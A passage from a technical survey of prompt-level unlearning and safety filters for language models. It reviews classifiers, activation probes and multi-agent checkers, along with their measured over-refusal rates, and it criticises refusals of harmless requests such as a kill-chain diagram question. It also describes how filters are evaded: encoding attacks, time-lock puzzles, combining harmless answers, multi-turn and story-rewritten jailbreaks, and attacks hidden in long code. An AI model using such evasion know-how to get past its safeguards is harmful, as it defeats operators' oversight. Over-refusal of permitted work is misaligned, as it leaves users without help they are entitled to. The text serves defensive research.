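- It blocks 92.2% of the 1,000 questions about a target, or 922, and lets 78 through.
- It wrongly refuses 0.5% of the other 999,000, or about 4,995.

Only 922 of the 5,917 refusals are correct, or about 16%. In general, if a share $r$ of questions concerns a target, and the filter blocks a share $h$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, then

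$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{rh}{rh + (1-r)f}$$

In this example, $f$ would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.09% for half of the refusals to be correct. With $f$ at 0.5%, if the only target were a private person who comes up ten times in a million questions, the filter would refuse over 500 harmless questions for each one it correctly blocked.

The 0.5% figure is an upper limit, because Thaker and colleagues counted the questions that the model answered correctly, and a few of the missing answers may have been the model's own mistakes. But TOFU's questions are all about fictional authors. Real traffic contains many questions unrelated to the target, on which a filter should make fewer mistakes, and some about people with the same name, on which it may make more.

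Whether 4,995 wrong refusals, or one question in 200, are acceptable depends on what the filter is meant to hide. A company might accept that rate to keep weapons information from users, but it would be hard to justify for hiding a novelist's birthplace.

### Can a filter judge meaning at all?

Better training could reduce these errors, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give three arguments in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably judge texts by their meaning.

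Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to filters that must decide whether code is permissible from what it would do when run. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide this for every program if some behaviours are allowed and others aren't. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, but they point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice. The argument has little bearing on hiding facts about a person or a book, such as a birthplace, because those facts aren't programs.

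Their argument about output filters is more general. It has three premises:

1. If a text is forbidden, an encoded version of it is forbidden too, provided the user can decode it.
2. The model can follow an instruction to encode its answer.
3. The filter doesn't know which encodings the user can undo.

Let $\Sigma^n$ be all texts up to length $n$, and let $P$ be the permitted ones. Suppose some texts are permitted and some are forbidden. Then there is an encoding $g$ that turns a forbidden text $y$ into a permitted text $g(y)$. The filter can't rule out that the user knows how to turn $g(y)$ back into $y$, so by the first premise it must forbid $g(y)$ as well. This contradicts the assumption that $g(y)$ is permitted. The only consistent choices are therefore $P = \varnothing$, which forbids everything, and $P = \Sigma^n$, which permits everything.

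The proof depends on assuming that the user can decode anything they might be able to decode. A real filter can be based on what is likely. The word "Porto" could in theory be a code for anything, but it is almost always the name of a city. The user also has to tell the model which encoding to use, so a filter that checks both the question and the answer has information that a filter on the answer alone lacks. Glukhov and colleagues reply that such an instruction could be a program whose effect may be clear only once it runs. They also concede that current models make mistakes when transforming text, and that users generally don't know in advance which outputs a filter permits.

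Their last argument concerns an attack that needs no encoding. A user can ask for several harmless pieces of information in separate conversations and then combine them, as with the two facts that identify Camila Flores's child. Each piece is permissible, so even a perfect filter that checks each exchange separately would pass them all. This argument seems the most serious of the three for forgetting, because the attack requires only ordinary questions and a user who can combine the answers.

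Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their case on cryptography. Their main result concerns input filters and rests on these premises:

1. The filter runs much faster than the model. Otherwise the operator could simply use the filter as the model.
2. The filter must let ordinary questions through, and these are varied enough that a hidden message can pass for one of them.
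3. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that anyone can lock quickly but that take a fixed amount of computation to open.
4. The model opens such puzzles and follows the instructions inside.

If a filter has less time to run than the model it protects, a user can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that only the model has time to solve. The puzzle looks like an ordinary question, so the filter can't distinguish it from a harmless one.

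Cryptographers widely accept the third premise, but the fourth is a strong one. Ball and colleagues prove that such a model exists by building one, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, citing a flaw in Ethereum contracts that cost more than $60 million in 2016. That is a good reason to take the result seriously as a warning, though it doesn't show that any current chatbot behaves this way.

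They also prove that some harmful outputs are indistinguishable from safe ones, even for a filter that runs longer than the model. But they note that output filters are trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. An answer that names Marta Oliveira is easy to recognise. The answer "Porto" is hard to judge because the filter lacks information, and more computing time wouldn't help.

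These results rule out a guarantee, but most operators are asking for less than that. Glukhov and colleagues say that computer security is full of unsolvable problems that people manage with access controls and monitoring. A deployed filter is useful if it makes an attack so slow or unreliable that most people give up. Researchers can measure how much slower or less reliable a filter makes attacks.

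### Classifiers trained for the task

AI companies have published such measurements for weapons and cyberattacks, where they have the strongest reasons to invest in filters. The results only partly apply to making a model forget a person, because the companies tested their own products and the filters target whole fields of knowledge.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system of classifiers from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They wrote a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it. The permitted examples teach the classifiers what to leave alone. They also added paraphrases, translations and known jailbreak styles to the training data. A filter trained on these can avoid the failures that Pan and Wang found with other languages. One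 classifier checks the question. Another scores the answer token by token as the model writes it, and stops the model if the score gets too high.

They invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly all questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, that version refused too many harmless questions to be practical. A later version refused over 95% of a new set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more compute.

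A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported on Anthropic's next versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had found that checking the answer alone was a weakness, because some answers look harmless unless one knows the question. "Porto" gets through an output filter for the same reason. The team replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question.

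The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, so they looked for ways to use it less often. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which reads the activations (the numbers that the protected model computes while it works). At each token $t$ it estimates the probability of harm as

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. This costs almost nothing, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. If the probe's score is high, the system calls a separate classifier and combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. About 5.5% of traffic reached this second step.

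Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version with eight test questions. They counted a high-risk failure when one approach got detailed answers to more than five of them:

| Version | High-risk failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073 | 100 |
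| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Exchange classifier after a smaller classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The savings are large and easy to verify, but the gain in security is less certain than it appears from the rates. If the final version were no safer than the first, we would expect about 3.7 failures in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The versions also protected different models. Filters can be attacked too, and expert testers with automated tools found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort, for the version with the smaller classifier in front.

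The results support the claim that filters make attacks take more effort. The one high-risk failure of the final version took 30 hours to find, and the approach still didn't work on every one of the eight questions. Some attacks also make the model less capable. Two that Cunningham and colleagues tried lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49.0%.

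This protection works better for weapons information than for private facts. Someone trying to build a weapon needs many long and accurate answers, so a filter that spoils half of them is still largely effective. Someone looking for a hidden person's birthplace needs only a single one-word answer. Sharma and colleagues' testers extracted some harmful information without finding a universal jailbreak, and the same result for a private fact would be a complete failure.

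The refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals per million questions, including the correct ones, while the GPT-4 filter in the earlier example would wrongly refuse nearly 5,000. But an average over all traffic can hide frequent wrong refusals for a few users. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured how error rates differ by type of request. Their chosen probe, which checks questions for signs of a cyberattack, wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 6.7% of harmless questions about security. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% and 14.1% respectively.

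Kramár and colleagues accepted this on purpose. When they set the probe's threshold, they gave the error rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks, because attacks are rare. They gave errors on harmless security questions less weight than either. Even with this weighting, a single missed attack counts for more than a single wrongly flagged ordinary request. If one request in a thousand were an attack, missing one would count about as much as wrongly flagging 100 ordinary requests.

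Their probe missed some of the same kinds of attack as forgetting prompts do. It missed 8.6% of plain attack requests, 26.3% of those that developed over a conversation, and 42.5% of those that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Simpler probes had particular trouble with very long inputs. One that averaged its score over the whole input missed 99.1% of attacks hidden in long stretches of code, since a few suspicious lines hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The chosen probe instead takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, and it missed 3.0% of these attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the overall error was lower than either achieved alone, although the margins of error were wide.

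Probes are also partly outside the scope of the theorem about input filters, which covers filters without access to the model's internals. If a model decodes a hidden message, its activations may show it. Other developers are adopting probes too. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations, alongside refusals trained into the model and later checks for abuse, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

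Filters on the most capable models can still cause many refusals. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and often passes a blocked question to a less capable Opus model instead of refusing it. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused. Benchmarks contain many more such questions than ordinary traffic does, though a biology student may ask questions similar to those in the benchmark.

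Anthropic also had to decide whether users should know that a filter had acted. It first hid Fable 5's safeguards on developing advanced language models, then reversed the decision. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company explains that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It nevertheless calls hiding them "the wrong tradeoff". The choice is harder for an operator who wants a model to forget, because a visible refusal reveals that there is something to find. But if the filter makes the model claim ignorance, a user whose harmless question was blocked by mistake cannot know that an answer existed.

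## Dividing the check among several agents

An operator can also divide the check among several instances of a language model, each with its own prompt. Researchers call these instances agents, although most only read some text and pass a result to the next one. *AutoDefense* (2024) used agents to defend against jailbreaks. The agents read each answer before the user saw it and replaced harmful answers with a refusal. A year later, Sanyal and Mandal used agents for unlearning in ALU (Agentic LLM Unlearning). These agents try to edit the target out of an answer and refuse only if that fails.

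### How ALU handles a question

ALU has four agents, which normally run on the same base model:

1. The answering agent replies to the question as it would without any unlearning. Its prompt doesn't mention the targets.
2. The auditor reads the question, the reply and the list of targets, and names every target that the reply refers to, directly or indirectly. For each one, it writes $k = 5$ edited versions of the reply.
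3. The critic rates each version from 1, if it clearly reveals a target, to 5, if it contains no trace of one.
4. The system keeps the $j$ versions with the highest ratings. If their mean rating is at least 4, the composer merges them into one answer. Otherwise the user gets a refusal.

Each agent's prompt also contains 7 to 10 worked examples, so ALU is a multi-shot method.

Here is an invented run for the question about Viktor Krum's evening at the Yule Ball, with Hermione Granger on the list of targets. The answering agent replies that Krum took Hermione to the ball and that Ron Weasley was jealous. The auditor finds Hermione in the reply and writes five versions without her name. One mentions only that Krum enjoyed himself, while another says he danced with Harry's cleverest friend. The critic rates the five versions 5, 5, 4, 2 and 2. If $j$ is 3, the mean of the best three is about 4.7,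 and the composer merges them. If $j$ is 5, the mean of all five is 3.6, and the user gets a refusal.

ALU answered that Krum attended as the Durmstrang champion, chose to enjoy the event quietly and had a good time. This answer doesn't hint at Hermione, whereas the answers from the plain instruction and ICUL both named her. Sanyal and Mandal present it as a good balance between secrecy and usefulness. But ALU seems to have invented the quiet evening, since Krum opens the dancing with Hermione in the novel. A test that checks only for references to the target can't detect this kind of error.

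### The argument for the design, and its weak points

ALU's design seems to have two advantages over a forgetting prompt. The answering agent has no instruction to withhold anything, so a jailbreak has no such instruction to override. The system also checks the answer, which often reveals the target of an indirect question. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes changing outputs as "more direct and precise" than changing the input.

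The first advantage is real, but it moves the problem to the auditor, which does have an instruction and reads the user's question, including any story, emotional appeal or long run of examples. Sanyal and Mandal assume that users have no access to the agents, and warn that anyone who did might manipulate them. Users can't see the agents' prompts or drafts, but what they write still reaches the auditor.

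The auditor needs to see the question because an answer such as "Porto" may be revealing only in context. The auditor also runs on the same base model as the answering agent and has learned the same facts, so it is more likely than an outside filter to identify the author of *The Tin Harbour*. The design therefore solves one of the main problems with filters, but it exposes the auditor to the user's text.

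The critic is a limited check on the auditor because it rates only the edited versions of a reply. If the auditor finds no target, there are no edited versions, and the original reply goes to the user. So if the auditor overlooks a tenth of the revealing replies, the rest of the system can't catch them.

No agent checks the composer's answer either. The composer is instructed to leave out any clue about the targets, but is also told that the versions it receives have already been cleaned. This could be a problem when the versions keep different details. "A student at Hogwarts", "a girl with excellent marks" and "a friend of Harry's" are each harmless, but a merged answer with all three comes close to naming Hermione. Checking the merged answer would be an improvement and would take fairly little extra computation.

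### ALU's results

In the Harry Potter experiment, ALU on GPT-4o scored 9.5 on both direct and indirect questions, while the plain instruction scored 8.1 on direct questions and 4.5 on indirect ones. ALU's advantage was therefore larger on indirect questions, which forgetting prompts handle worst. ALU scored 8.0 on jailbreak prompts, to which it sometimes replied "I don't know", and 9.0 after 128 prepended pairs. On Llama-3.2 3B, its score fell to 6.0 for questions in other languages, compared with 3.2 for the instruction.

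Each class had only a few questions, and the GPT-4o results are also biased in ALU's favor. GPT-4o was both the judge and the model behind ALU's critic, and the two roles involved almost the same task. ALU could therefore discard answers that the judge would rate badly, while the other methods had no such screening step. The Llama results don't have this bias.

Sanyal and Mandal also contradict themselves about ALU's leaks. They say they saw no indirect leaks in any setting, but elsewhere report a few indirect references when the list of targets grew to around 1,000.

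On TOFU, with Llama-2-7B and 20 authors to forget, ALU had a ROUGE-L score of 0.054 on the forgotten authors and 0.772 on the others. The best weight-changing method in the comparison, which trains the model to reply "I don't know" about the forgotten authors, scored nearly as well, with 0.060 and 0.753. Gradient difference, another weight-changing method, had a better score on the forgotten authors, 0.003, but only 0.491 on the others.

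A score of 0.054 probably reflects refusals. An edited answer would usually repeat some words from the question, and that overlap alone gave Llama-2-7B a score of 0.36 before it had learned anything about the authors. Sanyal and Mandal say that the critic rates refusals lower than informative answers, but the prompt they print has it rate only how well a version hides the targets, so "I cannot answer this question" would deserve a 5.

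The score of 0.772 for the other authors is also hard to interpret because the comparison omits the same model's score without ALU. The two scores should match, since ALU is supposed to leave unrelated answers alone. In TOFU's original tests, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B scored 0.98. Either ALU suppressed some answers that it should have passed, or this copy of the model had learned the material less well.

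Sanyal and Mandal repeated the test on many other models. These are some of the results on TOFU:

| Model | Forgotten authors: instruction | Forgotten authors: ALU | Other authors: instruction | Other authors: ALU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.408 | 0.119 | 0.497 | 0.598 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.331 | 0.098 | 0.621 | 0.725 |
| Phi-4 | 0.288 | 0.049 | 0.600 | 0.775 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.192 | 0.031 | 0.800 | 0.880 |

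ALU did better than the instruction on every model, for both groups of authors. But its lead on the forgotten authors shrank from 0.289 on the smallest model to 0.161 on the largest. That lead might shrink further on the much stronger models of 2026, which nobody seems to have tested this way.

An ablation on TOFU gives little support to the idea that the unrestricted first answer makes ALU robust. Without the answering agent, the score for forgotten authors barely changed, from 0.054 to 0.056, and the score for the other authors fell from 0.772 to 0.739. Sanyal and Mandal conclude that the answering agent mainly improves the quality of the answers. However, TOFU's questions name their targets and contain no jailbreaks, so the ablation doesn't test the cases in which the first answer is supposed to add robustness. Repeating it on the Harry Potter questions would be much more informative,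 as would removing the critic, which Sanyal and Mandal consider arguably the most important part.

### False alarms, gaps and running time

Sanyal and Mandal tested for over-refusal with a list of 75 TOFU targets and 100 questions unrelated to them. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ALU wrongly withheld information in seven cases. They found no significant loss on larger models, but 100 questions are too few to establish that a system is ready for heavy use. Even if a model wrongly refuses none of the 100 questions, its true rate of wrong refusals could plausibly be as high as 3%.

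ALU can also leave an obvious gap. In one chemistry example, the list of targets included sulphur, and someone asked what gunpowder is. ALU named the other ingredients and added "some other element". A user can tell from this answer that an ingredient is missing and easily look it up. The agents also sometimes removed chemical elements that weren't on the list. Sanyal and Mandal attribute this to the close connections between chemical compounds and elements, which the biographies in TOFU and WPU don't have.

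ALU was slower than ICUL except with the longest list of targets. It took 36 seconds regardless of the number of targets, while ICUL took 9 seconds with 20 targets, 32 with 100 and 61 with 200. ALU's time can't be strictly constant, though, because the auditor has to read the whole list and writes five versions for every target it finds.

The same comparison gives 4,017 seconds for NPO, a weight-changing method. But NPO trains the model once, whereas ALU makes its extra calls for every question. If the 36 seconds are for a single question, ALU would have used more time than NPO's training after 112 questions.

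*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, also notes that ALU needs more computation per answer than similar methods. The survey's claim that ALU scales to thousands of targets without losing performance goes beyond the evidence, since the longest list in Sanyal and Mandal's tests had 1,000 names, most of them fillers.

### AegisLLM

*AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks both the question and the answer but edits neither. An orchestrator checks whether the question concerns a forbidden subject. If so, a deflector returns a fixed refusal. If not, a responder answers and an evaluator checks the answer. If the evaluator flags a problem, the question goes back to the orchestrator, which takes the flag into account and can send the question to the deflector.

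Cai and colleagues' main example is a question about how to visualise the stages of a cybersecurity incident. The orchestrator lets it through, and the responder describes the "kill chain", a common model of how attacks unfold. The evaluator rejects the answer, and the user gets a refusal. The paper presents the refusal as a success, but security staff routinely use such diagrams. Whether the refusal is right depends on how broadly the operator defines the forbidden subject.

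As well as writing prompts by hand, Cai and colleagues use a tool called DSPy, which tries out different instructions and worked examples, measures how well each combination classifies a set of labelled questions, and uses the results to choose what to try next. For WMDP, they gave it 50 questions from that benchmark and 50 from MMLU, using 20 of the 100 to train the orchestrator's prompt and the other 80 to compare candidate prompts.

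These are their results on Llama-3-8B, with methods from earlier sections for comparison:

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | WMDP chemistry (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70.8 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 63.1 | 7.99 |
| Plain instruction | 40.5 | 26.9 | 35.8 | 41.0 | 4.53 |
| Filter from Thaker and colleagues | 61.2 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 55.3 | 6.14 |
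| RMU | 28.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 7.19 |
| AegisLLM | 25.4 | 24.4 | 27.2 | 58.4 | 7.57 |

AegisLLM came closest to 25% on all three hazardous subjects and kept more general ability than the other methods. The plain instruction again lowered scores broadly, removing 66% of the model's above-chance score in hazardous biology and 58% on MMLU, much as it had in two other groups' tests.

### Why the WMDP scores are near 25%

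The scores near 25% are less impressive than they look because the system produces them by design. When AegisLLM flags a multiple-choice question, the deflector picks an option at random. Sanyal and Mandal changed ALU in a similar way for WMDP. If the auditor finds a hazardous subject, a separate agent picks a random option instead of the critic and composer running.

Suppose that a system flags a share $d$ of the questions, and that the unprotected model answers a share $a$ of all questions correctly. If flagged questions are about as difficult as the others, the expected accuracy is

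$$0.25\,d + (1 - d)\,a$$

Cai and colleagues published how many questions AegisLLM flagged, so their results on Llama-3-8B provide a check on this formula:

| Subject and version of the prompt | Questions flagged (%) | Accuracy by the formula (%) | Accuracy reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, original | 87.6 | 30.7 | 32.0 |
| Cybersecurity, original | 67.1 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Chemistry, original | 67.4 | 33.5 | 35.8 |
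| Biology, optimised | 99.1 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Cybersecurity, optimised | 97.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Chemistry, optimised | 97.3 | 25.7 | 27.2 |

The formula comes within about two points in every row. Accuracy here is another way of reporting how many questions the system flagged, and it doesn't measure how well the agents hide knowledge in written answers.

Several agents probably weren't needed for this result either. The paper describes the evaluator as reading the question and the answer, but the published code for unlearning gives it only the answer. On WMDP the answer is a single letter, which gives the evaluator almost no information. The orchestrator must have done nearly all the filtering, so the scores mainly show that a better prompt greatly improves an input filter.

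The optimised prompt may also have taught the orchestrator to recognise WMDP. One WMDP question asks what number a short piece of code returns. On a small DeepSeek-R1 model, the orchestrator let this question through with the original prompt but flagged it with the optimised one, on the grounds that understanding functions helps people find vulnerabilities. Flagging it is correct on WMDP, which deliberately includes background knowledge, but the same reasoning would block a lot of ordinary programming help.

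Optimisation had a mixed effect on general questions. The share of MMLU questions that the system flagged rose from 5.4% to 8.3% on Llama-3-8B but fell from 12.7% to 7.5% on the DeepSeek model.

### AegisLLM on TOFU and jailbreaks

For TOFU, Cai and colleagues used a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as the responder and other models as the checkers. With Llama-3-8B checking, AegisLLM withheld answers to 97.8% of the questions about 20 forgotten authors, compared with 62.3% for a single output filter on the same model. The additional check helped much less with the far larger Qwen2.5-72B, where AegisLLM withheld 99.8% and the single filter 97.5%.

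Nearly all of these questions name the author, and the orchestrator has a list of the names. The checkers had not learned the fictitious biographies, so they would have little information with which to identify an author from a description alone. The published comparison also does not report how often the system refused questions about the other authors. A filter can score high on the forget questions by blocking nearly everything, as Llama-2-7B did in the tests by Thaker and colleagues.

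The jailbreak tests do measure over-refusal. StrongREJECT scores how much harmful help a model gives in response to jailbreaks, so lower is better. PHTest contains harmless requests that look dangerous. Cai and colleagues compared several defences on Llama-3-8B:

| Defence | StrongREJECT score | Harmless requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 85.8 | 7.1 |
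| Llama Guard 3, a trained classifier | 0.039 | 80.2 | 13.9 |
| A second instance that examines the answer | 0.030 | 49.0 | 46.0 |
| A reminder in the prompt | 0.015 | 32.6 | 55.7 |
| AegisLLM | 0.038 | 88.5 | 7.9 |

The remaining harmless requests got partial refusals. AegisLLM halved the StrongREJECT score with almost no increase in full refusals, whereas the defences with lower scores refused about half of the harmless requests.

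But on StrongREJECT, AegisLLM was no better than Llama Guard, a single classifier. Its advantage was in over-refusal, partly because Cai and colleagues had optimised the orchestrator and the evaluator on 50 requests from each of these two benchmarks.

They also tested how quickly the system could adapt to the 15 strongest attacks in StrongREJECT. After seeing five examples of each of five attacks, it refused 60.7% of requests across all 15. With examples of all 15 attacks, it still refused only 73.0%.

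### When checkers share a blind spot

Cai and colleagues argue that specialised agents give a system several complementary lines of defence. This argument can be very strong if the agents make their mistakes independently. For example, if three agents each independently miss 10% of leaks, all three miss the same leak with probability $0.1^3$, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that the checkers share a blind spot, a kind of leak that none of them can recognise. If it accounts for a share $b$ of leaks, and each checker misses a share $m$ overall, then $n$ checkers together miss

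$$b + (1 - b)\left(\frac{m - b}{1 - b}\right)^n$$

With $m$ at 10% and $b$ at 5%, the difference is large:

| Number of checkers | Leaks missed if independent (%) | Leaks missed with a 5% blind spot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.26 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5.01 |
| 10 | 0.00000001 | 5.00 |

With three checkers, about 50 times as many leaks get through as would without the shared blind spot. Adding a second checker provides nearly all the possible benefit, and even a hundred checkers would not bring the leak rate below 5%.

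Agents on the same base model are likely to have such blind spots. If the model handles Thai poorly, so do the auditor and the critic, which may partly explain ALU's lower score on Llama-3.2 3B in other languages. If the model hasn't learned who wrote a book, no agent built on it will detect that a question about the book concerns the author.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) hints at how large the overlap can be in practice. The system checks the question and the answer separately. Its evaluation covered three models, more than 1,400 harmful queries and ten kinds of jailbreak. The question check detected 93.1% of the attacks and both checks together detected 93.9%, so the answer check caught only about 12% of the attacks that the question check missed. If it had caught half of them, the total would have been nearly 97%. But the overlap may be smaller than this suggests, because some of the missed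 attacks may have produced harmless answers that the answer check had no reason to flag.

Operators could reduce the overlap by using different base models for different agents, although a model from another developer may not know the facts it is supposed to protect. They could also give the agents different information, since checks on the question tend to fail in different cases from checks on the answer.

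Adding checkers also increases false alarms. If any one of three checkers can block an answer, and each wrongly blocks 2% of harmless answers, the system wrongly blocks about 5.9% of them when the mistakes are independent. The figure would be lower if the checkers tended to make the same mistakes, so the independence that reduces leaks also increases over-refusal. ALU avoids some over-refusal because its auditor checks again before editing, and a false alarm may slightly alter the answer rather than block it.

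### Replications and successors

*AutoDefense*, the earliest of these systems, has been tested independently. In its full form, one agent analyses the intention behind an answer, another infers what the user must have asked, and a judge decides whether the answer is safe. The agents see only the answer, so they are not directly exposed to the user's wording as ALU's auditor is. However, they could not infer from the answer "Porto" that the question was about Marta Oliveira. The system reportedly reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 from 55.74% to 7.95%.

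In *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wit and Pang (2025) rebuilt the defence with one, two and three agents and tested it against the original attack and two others. The versions with several agents missed fewer harmful answers than the single agent. They also blocked more harmless ones and needed more computation, and how well they worked depended on the attack. These results roughly match the arithmetic for checkers whose mistakes partly overlap.

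Wit and Pang relied on a single stronger model, such as GPT-4.1, to decide which answers were really harmful. They justify using several weaker agents on the grounds that the stronger model can cost up to ten times as much as GPT-3.5. An operator who can afford the stronger model might do better using it as the only checker than using three weaker agents. Their study doesn't settle this, because they treat the stronger model's verdicts as correct.

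There seems to be no independent replication of ALU, and the surveys that describe it don't test it. Most of the related work from 2026 deals with jailbreaks in general. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) includes AutoDefense and a plain safety prompt among its baselines. *HoneyTrap* (2026) targets attacks that develop over several turns, which most earlier defences don't explicitly address. *GuardrailAgent* collects new jailbreaks from the web and adds the ones it missed to its knowledge bases. In a test of this feedback, its average detection rate reached 80.0% after 90 adversarial prompts.

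*Agentic Unlearning* (2026) addresses a different problem from ALU, despite the similar name. It removes private data from an agent's weights and external memory together, because data left in one can return to the other. ALU could have a similar problem if its operators store drafts. The answering agent writes out the hidden facts in full whenever a question calls for them, so the stored drafts would gradually form a new file on the person who asked to be forgotten.

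## Detecting first, or judging the answer afterwards

An operator can also add steps around a single model instead of running a team of agents like ALU's. In most of these designs, a detector first checks whether a question calls for intervention, so harmless questions reach the model unchanged. PoRT, a 2026 design, instead judges the question together with the model's draft answer.

### What detection adds to an instruction

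Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *DRAGON* how much a detector can help. They gave a Llama-2-7B model trained on TOFU an instruction listing the 20 authors to forget. When they added the instruction to every question, the model scored only 4% on its knowledge of the other authors. When they used a classifier to pick out questions about the 20 authors and added the instruction only to those, it scored 85%, close to the 87% it scored with no instruction. The model forgot the 20 authors almost completely with either method of adding the instruction.

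Detection helped much less with hazardous knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, the same combination of classifier and instruction lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions only from 64.3% to 63.6%. In a separate test, this kind of classifier recognised 84.2% of those questions. If the model had guessed at random on that share of the questions, it would have scored about 31%, so the instruction must have had little effect. A detector protects the answers to harmless questions, but the operator still needs an effective way to handle the questions it flags.

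### Corrupting the question

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ECO, a method that damages the question so the model can't process it properly, rather than relying on the model to follow instructions. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. If ECO's classifier flags a question, the system changes the first number in every token's embedding, and the model answers the damaged version.

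ECO could simply refuse. But Liu and colleagues want the model to behave as if it had never seen the data, and such a model would be very unlikely to give a stock refusal. They therefore adjust the strength of the corruption, $\sigma$, until the model's scores on the forget set resemble those they would expect from a retrained model. Let $d(\sigma)$ be the gap between the actual and the expected scores. ECO tries a slightly stronger and a slightly weaker corruption, estimates the slope, and moves $\sigma$ in the direction that narrows the gap:

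$$\sigma_{k+1} = \sigma_k - \eta\,\frac{d(\sigma_k + \mu) - d(\sigma_k - \mu)}{2\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the size of the trial change and $\eta$ controls the size of the step. Suppose a retrained model should score 0.40, and the corrupted model scores 0.60 at strength 9 and 0.52 at strength 11. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.12, so with $\mu = 1$ the slope is −0.04, and ECO makes the corruption stronger. The operator has no retrained model to measure, so they must estimate the target of 0.40. For multiple-choice questions, the target can be the score from random guessing.

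ECO has only one number to tune for the main model, and its classifier is separate and small. Liu and colleagues applied it to 100 models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters and reported almost no side effects on unrelated questions. However, the operator has to be able to change the embeddings, which a business that rents a model through an ordinary text API can't do.

ECO's classifier also had an easy task on TOFU. Liu and colleagues trained it on the entire forget set because they assumed that the set fully captures the target and that the classifier doesn't need to generalise beyond it. They expect attackers, but assume that attackers' questions come from the same distribution as ordinary ones. These assumptions leave out most of the reworded and indirect questions that cause trouble for forgetting prompts.

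### DRAGON's detector

DRAGON works entirely with text, so an operator can use it with a rented model. For personal data, its detector gives each question $x$ the score

$$f(x) = \text{EM}(x) + \max_u \text{sim}(e_u, e_x) + I\big(p_F(x) > \tau_1\big)$$

The first term is 1 if the question contains a target's name and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the highest similarity between the question's embedding and those of stored questions about the target. The third is 1 if a small trained classifier labels the question as private. DRAGON intervenes if the total exceeds a threshold. Wang and colleagues tried thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9.

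A name adds 1 to the score, so it is practically enough to trigger the detector. DRAGON would intervene if someone asked how many letters are in "Marta Oliveira", the name of an invented novelist. "Who wrote *The Tin Harbour*?" doesn't name her, so DRAGON would catch it only if the classifier flagged it or the store contained a very similar question.

Lowering the threshold would catch more indirect questions, but it would also wrongly flag many more questions about other authors. On TOFU, the detector flagged none of those questions at a threshold of 0.9, 2.8% at 0.7, and 24.7% at 0.6.

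The detector also needs a lot of preparation. For each question to forget, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model writes four paraphrases, and the system stores the one closest in meaning. For personal data, it stores only the embeddings, not the answers, to limit the damage if someone steals the database. But the operator also has to keep the names, because the first term in the formula needs them.

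Wang and colleagues' claim that their method needs no retain data is true only in a narrow sense. They trained the WMDP classifier on 300 synthetic harmful questions combined with ordinary questions from MMLU. For a benchmark on copyrighted books and news, they trained part of the detector on both the text to forget and the text to keep.

### What the model does after a detection

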